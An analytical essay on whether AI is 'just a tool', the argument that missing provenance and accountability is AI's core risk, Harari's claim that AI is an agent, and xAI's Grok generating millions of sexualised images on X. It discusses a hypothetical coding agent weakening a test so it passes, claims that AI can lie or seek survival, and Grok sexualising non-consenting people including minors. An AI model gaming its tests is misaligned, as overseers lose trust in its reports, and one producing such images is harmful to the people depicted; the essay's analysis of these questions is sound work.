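# Whether AI is just a tool, and whether its main risk is missing provenance and accountability

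## What the two claims say

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is "just a tool" is common in public debate about computer systems that produce text, images, predictions and decisions. People use it to calm fears of machines with minds of their own and to settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. People who make this "tool claim" mean several different things by it.

A separate claim, the "provenance argument", is that the core risk of AI is intelligence whose origins, context and answerable persons nobody can establish, and that developers, the companies that build AI systems, are wrong to make them more capable before fixing that. Provenance is a checkable record of where data, a model, an output or an action came from and what people or programs did to it.

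An invented case makes both claims easier to test. A self-employed nurse asks her bank for a car loan, and the bank's AI system refuses her. The bank's letter cites unstable income, because two years ago she earned almost nothing during seven months of parental leave. Nobody at the bank wrote a rule about nurses or parental leave. The bank bought the model from a vendor, who had adjusted its numerical settings until it reproduced the patterns in its training data, a large set of past lending decisions.

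### Four meanings of "just a tool"

Calling AI just a tool can mean that it has no purposes of its own. Leo XIV (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, written for a Rome meeting on AI and corporate governance, called AI "above all else a tool", a phrase he took from Pope Francis. He wrote that tools point back to the human intelligence that made them and draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. The theologian Christopher Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, reads the phrase as an answer to public exaggerations of AI's potential to rival humans in intelligence, personality and agency, and as a reminder that people are morally responsible for how they design and use technology. The phrase carries both ideas, but they are separate. Knowing that the bank's system had nothing against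 the nurse doesn't settle who owes her an explanation.

A stronger meaning of "just a tool", and probably the hardest to defend, is that AI is neutral until somebody uses it. Vidhya Belapure, in *The Real Crisis Isn’t AI, It’s Us*, argues that technology has always been neutral and always will be, and compares AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power and a hammer, which can build a house or injure someone. But Belapure's own text partly undercuts this claim. It lists the creators of AI among those who determine its impact, and it grants that companies engineer social media platforms to keep people hooked. It is hard to see how a product designed to hook people can be neutral until someone uses it. Belapure answers that a healthy society would reform such products, but that concerns who should fix them and doesn't support the neutrality claim. James Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just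 a tool for learning*, similarly argues that the word "tool" disguises how far the technology guides university students' thinking. And if the vendor's lending data came from loan officers who distrusted applicants with gaps in their income, the model was biased against the nurse before the bank started using it.

Others mean that responsibility stays with people. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in a podcast that however autonomous an AI may be, "some human has to be responsible for what it does", because law and society depend on people being real. TechRadar covered the podcast in January 2026, and SoylentNews reposted the article as *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI*. Lanier's claim is more a demand than a description, and it leaves open which human is responsible. Belapure thinks the public blames companies too readily and compares this to blaming the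 cigarette maker when you bought the pack and lit the match yourself. Meghan Houser, in The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, wants more attention on the makers, because the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing now. She calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass responsibility along until no one holds it. By Belapure's reasoning, the nurse would hold responsible the bank that installed the system and accepted its logic, while by Houser's she would hold the vendor responsible as well.

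The last meaning is that society can manage AI as it has managed earlier technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) view AI as a tool that people can and should control, which they argue requires neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that he expects AI to transform cognitive work, but over decades, because so many bottlenecks lie between a more capable system and its economic effects.

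The sharpest reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong, particularly the claim that controlling it doesn't require breakthroughs. It also objects to inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. This objection is fair, since a technology could spread slowly and still be new in kind. Narayanan himself said in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. So this meaning is a forecast, and events could prove it wrong without showing anything about whether AI has purposes or who should answer for it.

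Several of the writers hold some of these views and reject others. Lanier insists on human responsibility and says he does not care how autonomous the system is, so his position does not depend on the claim that AI lacks purposes. Christine Haskell, in TDAN's *AI Is Not Just a Tool*, agrees that a model is not a person and has no consciousness, but she denies that it is neutral, because its training data, objectives and guardrails already contain choices that it will repeat at scale. She objects to comparing AI with a camera because a photographer can see that a photograph is blurred and take another, whereas a model's error in flagging a teacher as a cheat is not visible in the same way, so the teacher needs evidence and an appeal.

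Olivia Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports on a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat AI somewhat as medieval English law treated animals. Weinstock says that dogs a thousand years ago "were a tool for hunting, protection, and killing". Dogs plainly have purposes of their own, yet the law managed dangerous ones through their owners. Someone who thinks that AI systems pursue goals can therefore still believe that responsibility stays with people and that institutions can cope. Equally, if an AI system wants nothing, it does not follow that the user is to blame, because the vendor and whoever assembled the lending records also contributed to the decision to refuse the nurse.

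### The provenance argument, step by step

*Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, a Queen's University piece on AI in medical training, says that when people delegate decisions, responsibility remains but becomes harder to trace. This links the two claims, because Lanier's principle is of little use to the nurse if nobody can find the human it refers to.

Accountability is a named party's duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, which may or may not depend on fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay misses much of what is useful in the broader idea of responsibility. For example, the nurse might receive a settlement and never learn why the bank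 refused her. Context means the circumstances needed to interpret an output or action correctly, such as the date, purpose and limits of its source. Seven months without income should be interpreted differently if the file mentions parental leave.

No single author seems to have set out the whole provenance argument. What follows is a composite, and its premises have different defenders:

1. To hold someone to account for a harm, people must know who contributed to it and what those contributors knew or could have known.
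2. Finding that out requires provenance and context.
3. Current AI systems lack them.
4. Without them, more capability multiplies the harms that nobody answers for.

These premises lead first to the conclusion that unanswerable intelligence is the core risk of AI, and then to the conclusion that records and duties should come before more capability.

The opening premise is sound for accountability but too strong for liability. Farrar describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to help people start and run businesses. It told owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers. To judge whether anyone was careless, we would need to know who chose and tested the system and what the tests found. But a law that ignores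 fault could make the city pay without that information, and the Harvard group counts MyCity among the easy cases because it has a clear owner.

Even perfect records would not always close what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame for a harm. The records might show that everyone involved acted reasonably and the harm happened anyway.

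### What there is to record

Whether current systems lack provenance depends a good deal on the kind of provenance. There are at least four kinds, and the loan refusal involves all of them.

- **Data provenance** covers where the training data came from, who collected it and for what purpose. The Blog of the APA (2023), in a post on automated decisions that also uses a lending example, points out that bias in computer systems often arises because the historical data came from biased human decisions. A proper record would tell the nurse's lawyer which lenders made the old decisions, in which years and under what rules.
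- **Model provenance** covers who built the model, from what earlier model, and which changes they made in which version. Suppose the vendor updated the model nine days before the refusal. Without a version history, nobody can say whether the nurse would have got her loan the week before.
- **Output provenance** covers how a particular result came about: the inputs, the sources and the version of the model behind it. The letter says "unstable income". A record of the inputs would show that the system received monthly totals and no reason for the gap. The APA post describes this limit as well, since a computer can only process the sorts of data that somebody equipped it to receive. A human loan officer could have asked.
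- **Action provenance** covers what a system did in the world, on whose instructions and with whose permission. It matters most for AI agents, systems that take several steps towards a goal and act through software with limited supervision. If an agent closed the nurse's application and passed the refusal to a credit agency, somebody should be able to say who set it running and whether it had authority to share the result.

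These records point to different people. Data and model records point mostly to the developer. Output records also point to the deployer, the party that offers the system in a service, which here is the bank. Action records may point to an operator, the person who started a particular agent. The claim that "current AI systems lack provenance" is therefore too broad. A bank has its own reasons to keep application files, so it may have a good record of the nurse's refusal but know almost nothing about the data used to train the model it bought.

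### Where the argument comes from

The concern about accountability predates modern AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits them for machine learning. "Many hands" is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. "Bugs" is the habit of dismissing software errors as unavoidable. The "computer as scapegoat" is blaming the machine as if it were a moral actor. "Ownership without liability" is when companies own software but deny responsibility for it.

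The nurse could run into all four, but better records would help mainly with many hands, and to some extent with bugs, by showing whether somebody knew of the error. A vendor whose contract disclaims all responsibility can keep perfect records and still owe her nothing, which is why the provenance argument includes duties as well as records. The tool claim helps with the scapegoat problem, because anyone who holds that AI has no purposes of its own has particular reason to reject "the system refused you" as an answer.

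The concern with training data came later. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that developers were training language models on collections of text too large to document afterwards. They recommended gathering no more data than a project could afford to document, which already puts documentation before size.

Recent versions go further, and some come from people with something to sell. Haskell, who runs an advisory and training practice for people who work with data, asks for provenance and a chain of custody for what models claim, and wants governance "before scale, not after harm". In *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*, Yaniv Tal (2026), founder and chief executive of the company Geo, argues that oversight needs a record of sources and that human review weakens as systems become more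 capable. *Preserving Attribution and Accountability in AI-Scale Systems*, a 2026 post about a journal article, treats stable attribution as a precondition of accountability and promotes its author's own framework, BlockClaim. These interests are a reason to look more closely at claims that provenance should be fixed first, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

BlockClaim is designed to preserve who claimed what and when, and to leave questions of truth and enforcement to other institutions. Its record of a claim can therefore be accurate even when the claim is false. Hu and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious formal method for calculating responsibility from records.

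### From the premises to the conclusions

The premise that capability multiplies unanswered harms most needs evidence. The number of these harms is the total number of harms, H, times the share for which nobody answers, u. Capability can push these in different directions. A better lending model might wrongly refuse fewer people, which lowers H for a given number of decisions, but the bank may then let it make many more decisions. The case that capability raises u is stronger. Weinstock describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which spreads the work over thousands of specialised subagents, so no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. This mechanism is plausible but is not yet a measurement of how often harms go unanswered.

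Even if u and H both rise, the word "core" needs more support. The Harvard proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Low-risk systems with owners are "Pomeranians", and dangerous ones with owners, such as a system that ranks emergency patients, are "pit bulls". An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is a "fox", because nobody is accountable for every version and society mostly tolerates it. "Wolves" are both dangerous and ownerless. In this scheme, missing accountability is at most half of the problem, because a dangerous system can kill people even when its owner is known.

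Defenders of the provenance argument can reply that accountability also helps prevent harm, because people who expect to answer for a harm take more care, so a lack of accountability makes other risks worse. If that effect is large, calling this lack the "core" risk is defensible as a statement about causes, but not if developers would take much the same risks even when they could be identified.

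The second conclusion also assumes that people can make the required records, and that the harm these records prevent outweighs both their expense and the benefits lost by delaying more capable systems. This is more plausible for some records than for others. Logging which version of a model refused the nurse is easy, but reconstructing the origin of every document in a vast body of training text years later may be impossible. One would also have to show that records and capability cannot advance together, and much of the dispute over what to build first is about this point. Haskell's demand is narrower than the composite argument here. She asks for governance before scale where a system affects identity, safety, pay or due process, and a bank could comply with that while its vendor went on training a more capable model.

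## Harari's argument that AI is an agent, and the replies

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos, the yearly meeting of the World Economic Forum, that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." His main illustration, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), compares AI to a knife. A person who picks up a knife chooses whether to make a salad or kill somebody, he said, whereas AI is a knife that can "decide by itself whether to cut salad or to ...".

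Harari called AI an agent because it learns, changes and makes decisions by itself, can invent things (including better knives), and can lie and manipulate. In a story he described as part history and part myth, Vortigern, king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari said leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries, but when they plan to use AI to fight wars, it doesn't occur to them that AI could take their power.

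### What the argument requires

Whether the argument works depends on what "agent" means. Something has causal agency if it affects what happens, as a thermostat does when it switches on a boiler. It has goal-directed agency if it selects steps towards an outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change. It has moral agency if it makes sense to praise or blame it for what it does. A guard dog has causal and goal-directed agency, but few people would hold it morally responsible for biting someone.

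If any event that makes a difference counts as a decision, then many AI systems make decisions by themselves. The lending model rejected the nurse's application although nobody at the bank had considered her case. But it only computed a result from her application, without pursuing any goal. To take power as the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries did, an AI system would have to pursue an outcome over time, and that outcome would have to conflict with what its users want.

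The word "murder" implies even more, because murder normally involves an intention for which we can blame the killer. Harari probably does not mean this. In the same talk he said that AIs "are obviously not persons", that they have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is no evidence that they feel anything. The reading that best fits the rest of the talk is that an AI system may choose a harmful step that no human chose. This claim about goal-directed agency is enough to support his warning, though it is hard to reconcile with his remark that mercenaries may rebel because they have minds of their own.

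Harari's claim that AI learns and changes by itself is weaker. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a test from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own observations and learning. A language model gets a mixed result. It learns from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and no designer wrote down most of what it can do. But a developer chose the data and the training method, and after release the model's numerical settings normally stay fixed until the developer changes them. The model can respond to what has happened so far within a single task, but this is a smaller change than Harari's phrase suggests.

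The claim that AI agents can acquire a will to survive has the least support. Harari said the last four years had demonstrated it, but he cited no experiment. He also argued from evolution that whatever wants to survive learns to lie, but this applies to AI systems only if they want to survive in the first place.

### Replies from defenders of the tool claim

Harari had made much the same argument earlier on *The Daily Show*. Anoush Margaryan answered it in *AI is not an agent*, an August 2025 essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. She describes three ways of framing AI: as a competitor that threatens to displace people, as a collaborator with its own agency, and as a tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes. She places Harari among those who see AI as a competitor, and she defends the tool framing. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention,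 regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that machines cannot currently do these things.

The word "currently" limits this claim to present machines, so evidence could overturn it. A coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) may draw up a plan, run a test and revise the plan when the test fails, which at least resembles forethought and self-correction. Margaryan could reply that the resemblance is superficial because the program intends nothing, but her argument would then depend entirely on intention, and the other items on her list would add little.

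Her tool framing is also partly a recommendation that people keep AI under their control. Someone can accept that recommendation and still think Harari describes AI correctly. His warning is even a reason to accept it, since people don't need to be urged to keep an ordinary tool, such as a hammer, under control.

Rainer Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) sets a stricter standard for agency, requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems don't meet this standard because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically, always producing the same output from the same input. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its manufacturers and operators correct it, which he takes as further evidence that it is a tool.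 He also denies that AI can lie, because a liar must know the truth and deliberately depart from it. In his view, complaints about a chatbot's false statements should therefore go to the organisation that operates it.

Rehak defines agency as requiring consciousness and responsibility, which makes it almost certain that no current system qualifies. That definition is reasonable for moral agency, but it doesn't answer the claim about goal-directed agency. People's ability to correct these systems is also weak evidence against that claim, since dogs pursue goals and their owners can retrain them.

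Rehak's more practical objection is that talk of agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy AI for their own purposes. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) raises a similar concern, describing an "agentic facade" in which a system's skilled mimicry looks like agency. It warns that describing AI in human terms can lead to misplaced trust and unclear accountability. It also mentions "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are blamed for a failure they had little control over.

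This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", though a description can be misused and still be accurate. Harari also didn't entirely hide the organisations, since he predicted that AI systems would probably be loyal to a corporation or government, most likely a Chinese or American one. That prediction creates a problem for his argument, because a system that faithfully serves a foreign company is much closer to being that company's tool than a mercenary who rebels. He seems to fear both outcomes, and they call for different precautions.

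Pope Leo XIV, who had already called AI "above all else a tool", returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, released in May 2026. Kamran Rehmat, writing in *Gulf Times*, quotes the pope as saying that an algorithm does not know "from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean" and that its learning "does not imply inner growth". Rehmat also reports that one critic thought this too mild, and compared calling AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance to recommending that people snort cocaine "with a pinch of salt".

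The pope's remarks concern understanding and inner life, so they count against AI having moral agency. A system without understanding or an inner life could still select its own steps towards a goal, and the pope and Harari hardly disagree about feelings. Mind Matters (2026), replying directly to the Davos talk, accepts that Harari's conclusions follow from his assumptions but rejects his metaphysics, particularly the assumption that humans are fundamentally like computers. Harari invites this objection when he asks whether predicting the next word is so different from what happens in a human mind. But his warning doesn't depend on the comparison, since a chess program can find a winning move without thinking the way a person does.

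### Agency as a matter of degree

Alan Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, take a middle position. They do not define agency as something that a system has or lacks. Instead they identify four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

1. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying concretely how.
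2. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human intervening.
3. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a goal, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type queries, choose and read papers, follow up references and write the text. WebGPT, an experimental language model that could search the web, could do some of this given only a subject. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so.

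Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they state that their paper is not about moral agency or consciousness. They also separate agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues say they are autonomous but lack agency.

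Here is how their criteria apply to a pocket calculator, an ordinary chatbot and a coding agent.

| | Calculator | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Very low: engineers fixed the procedure | High: nobody specifies the wording | High: the operator describes a result and leaves the changes open |
| Directness of impact | Low: a person reads the number and acts | Usually low: a person reads the text and acts | High if it can run commands without approval |
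| Goal-directedness | Very low | Moderate: training favours certain kinds of answer | High: it keeps working towards the result |
| Long-term planning | None | Limited, mostly within a conversation | Considerable: later changes depend on earlier ones |

A calculator is clearly a tool. Its user may not know how to do long division, but an engineer specified every step. A chatbot is harder to classify because nobody chose its words, yet they have little effect until somebody acts on them. A person who takes them for medical advice may do so immediately.

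How much agency the coding agent has depends partly on its permissions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which proposes an identity system for AI agents, warns that without traceable responsibility people must either accept the risk of abuse or see agents "downgraded to tools", with a human confirming each step. So the same model can be close to a tool or much less like one, depending on a setting. A programmer who approves 140 commands in an afternoon without reading them is, in effect, letting the agent act without confirmation.

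The four criteria are unweighted, which is a weakness. A thermostat does fairly well on two of them, because it acts directly on the world and behaves as if designed to reach a measurable objective. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) helps by grading systems on the complexity of their goals and on their generality, the range of tasks and roles in which they can work. A thermostat scores near the bottom on both. These grades don't establish the point at which a tool becomes an agent, and perhaps there isn't one, but they are more useful than the label "agent" for deciding how closely to supervise a system.

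### When the goal comes from outside

Rehak is right that people give AI systems their goals, but that doesn't mean people choose the steps. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass, where a test is a short program that checks whether other software works. The agent could fix the fault, rewrite the software to return the one answer the test looks for, or weaken the test until almost anything passes. Weakening the test does what the programmer literally asked, but the programmer didn't choose that step. Neither did the developer, who trained the model months earlier and has never seen this software. Agents sometimes take steps that their instructions forbid, but in this example the programmer didn't say whether the agent could change the test.

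The same thing happens when the results are good. Chan and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that seemed confusing at the time, the 37th of one game. Its designers wanted it to win, but they didn't pick that move. Companies have a commercial reason to want systems that are free to search more widely, because they may find better solutions than a person would. That freedom also makes the systems' steps harder to foresee.

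Rehak comes close to conceding Harari's point that AI is an agent. He explains that engineers originally called machines "autonomous" when they had more flexibility in how they reached a goal. In his account, people still set the goals and rules, and the system then "dynamically pursues the given tasks". That is a fair description of goal-directed agency. Vortigern also gave the mercenaries their goal, and employers give goals to their staff, so having a goal set by someone else can't distinguish a tool from an agent.

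Rehak can answer that developers chose the training process, so what it produces is primarily the result of their design decisions. This is a serious reply, but choosing a process is different from choosing everything it produces, just as a driving instructor doesn't choose her former pupils' routes. The reply works better as a point about responsibility, because a developer has a lot to explain if it knew that its training had rewarded shortcuts such as weakening tests.

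Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the agent itself did not choose. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system then selects one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. Models that "reason" may produce several solutions and keep the most frequent or highest-scoring one. Keshet calls this statistical selection. He argues that the system does not recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse any of them as its own conclusion.

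Keshet's account of training is incomplete, though. He writes that developers train these models to predict the next token and use sampling only afterwards. That leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens those that succeed. A coding agent trained this way has learned steps that get tests to pass, as well as steps that resemble what human programmers write. This adds to the evidence for goal-directed agency. But a system can be very good at reaching an outcome without endorsing anything, so Keshet's claim about choice could still be right, in which case nobody chose, in the full sense of the word, to weaken the test.

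### Whether determinism makes a system a tool

Rehak also argues that AI systems behave deterministically. He attributes the variation in systems such as ChatGPT to random settings that developers built in on purpose.

The technical claim is partly wrong. Even with random selection switched off, a language model on a company's servers may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and developers did not add this variation to make the system creative. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with how busy the server is. Batch size can slightly change how the computer rounds its arithmetic, and a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, after which the rest of the answer diverges.

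Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, however, if they accept a slower system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this even when random selection is on, by letting the user fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. In one configuration, this made the system 34.35% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own method.

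It would be strange if the difference between tools and agents depended on whether a system's output is random. A coding agent that weakens a test does not become a tool when someone fixes the random seed so that it weakens the same test every time. A roulette wheel is unpredictable but is not an agent. Keshet agrees with Rehak that these systems lack agency in the sense that matters for blame, but he doesn't rely on determinism. In his view, free will means acting for reasons and owning one's actions, so randomness could not give a system free will, and determinism alone would not rule it out.

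Repeatability helps more with investigating what an AI did than with deciding whether it is an agent. If the operator kept the model version, the inputs and the random seed, an engineer could run the coding agent again and watch it weaken the test. This works less well when an agent acts on live websites, because the websites will have changed.

### Behaviour and blame

Harari is right that some AI systems behave as agents, but wrong about AI in general. A coding agent with permission to run commands can affect the world through steps that no person chose, and it can adjust those steps when they fail. People who call AI a tool like to compare it to a knife. That comparison fits a calculator and, to some extent, a chatbot, but not a coding agent of this kind. None of this shows that any system wants to survive or wants power.

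An engineer might learn exactly where an AI agent's failure happened and still not know whether anyone was careless. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI agent as a software wrapper around a language model. The wrapper sends the model a task and a list of available tools, the model sends back text and instructions, and the wrapper accepts or rejects them. The paper treats the wrapper as responsible for accepting a bad instruction, but only in a causal sense, with no assumptions about intent or motivation.

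The philosophers set their most demanding conditions for moral agency. Keshet argues that responsibility requires someone who can commit to an action and recognise it as their own, which is why we don't blame a person for harm caused during an epileptic seizure. Commitment in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the person who has them. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken about anything. He thinks the same is true of language models, so responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. His argument is weakest on how anyone could establish this from outside. Part of his case is that there is no evidence that these systems have a first-person perspective, which is a good reason not to assume they have one but doesn't prove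 they lack one.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Jessica Dai (2024) shows that whether AI counts as an agent depends on the theory of agency. According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has a motivation that specifies how they should be, and acts to close the gap. Dai thinks a highly capable language model could qualify. Its learned settings and current activity would be the representation, while the user's request and the developer's later training would supply the motivation. On a rival view, which Dai draws from Charles Taylor, an agent decides according to its own desires, and AI does not qualify.

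Even on the more generous theory, List and Pettit hold an agent morally responsible only if it also faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that someone could argue that a language model meets all three conditions merely by selecting one text over another. For many harms, she doubts that a system meets the control condition, because it may represent one action as better and still be unable to take it. She concludes that people should treat AI as the outcome of political processes, in which humans with conflicting aims decided what to build.

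The disagreement about moral agency is real, but the practical question depends little on it. Rehak fears that calling AI an agent lets organisations escape responsibility, whereas Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility onto it. They point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. This comparison shows how a principal can be held responsible for steps it didn't choose, but it relies on negligence, and an employer who checked references and supervised properly may not have been negligent. Harari's question of whether countries should recognise AIs as legal persons is separate, since corporations and some rivers already have that status.

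The same difficulty arises for the programmer whose coding agent weakened a test. If faulty software then reaches customers, blaming the agent is probably a mistake, but calling it only a tool doesn't tell us who is to blame. We would have to ask whether the programmer could have expected the shortcut, whether the agent's developer had seen it before and kept quiet, and whether the programmer's employer had allowed enough time to check the work.

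## Grok's sexualised images and the defence that users are to blame

The programmer in the last example never asked for a weakened test, but the people who used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs got more or less what they asked for. If users are ever solely to blame for what an AI system does, they should be in this case.

### What happened on X

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time. Anyone could reply to a person's photograph, mention Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. xAI had already introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, during December users increasingly asked the X account to undress people. On 28 December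 the account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. Because a language model produced the apology, it committed nobody at xAI to anything, and Grok went on producing such images.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

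On 3 January X Safety, the company's safety account, responded to the criticism by warning that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk posted nearly the same sentence. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) reports that X Safety did not apologise for how Grok worked. A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) summed up the response as blaming the platform's users, and added that it wasn't clear what action, if any, X had taken against them.

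On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. A week later it promised to stop everyone from using Grok on X to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted by Matthews, 2026, in the Washington Times). Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. Conger and her colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when testers warned that the people did not consent.

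### How many images there were

Three groups sampled Grok's posts and counted different things. One of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is a campaigning research organisation that Musk sued in 2023 over its earlier work on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checks by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
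| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January, with no filter for content | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images met the Center's definition, and that the Center applied that share to about 4.6 million images. Chance can't explain the gap between the Times's 41% and the Center's 65%, because a random sample of that size should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Different definitions probably explain most of it. The Times called its estimate conservative and counted only women, whereas the Center also counted men and children,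 and included ordinary swimwear.

The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, before counting any mistakes in judging age. Even the lowest of these numbers is appalling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

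None of these methods checked whether the people pictured had consented. If a man asked for a picture of himself in swimming trunks, the picture would count as sexualised under the Center's definition. But 95% of the mentions of Grok that AI Forensics collected were replies to other people's posts, so it is unlikely that most users were editing pictures of themselves.

### Whether Grok was neutral until used

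xAI's system made each of these images on request and published it from an account that the company controlled. Belapure, who holds that technology is always neutral, compares AI to a hammer, but a hammer's manufacturer doesn't use the hammer for its customers or display the results.

The company's own comparison with uploading illegal images has a similar flaw. Someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, whereas a user who prompted Grok had a photograph of a stranger in ordinary clothes, and Grok made the illegal part. European law encourages this confusion. AI Forensics explains that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is based on the assumption that harmful content comes from users and the platform only hosts it. Grok's posts don't fit this division, because the same corporate group ran both the image generator and the platform that hosted the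 posts.

The company's earlier decisions also affected what users could do. Grok accepted plain requests, and AI Forensics stresses that nobody had to trick it. Its posts on X were public by default, whereas someone using a separate chatbot decides whether to share the result. Grok also operated within X, and *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger could take an ordinary photograph from somebody's post, sexualise it and circulate it on the same network.

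The best evidence against the claim that Grok is a neutral tool is that its output changed when its design did. In AI Forensics' data, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may explain some of that fall, because it changed who was making the images. Verified users made 22% of them before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. But the Times found that Grok also began to ignore most requests for bikinis, so the same request now had a different result.

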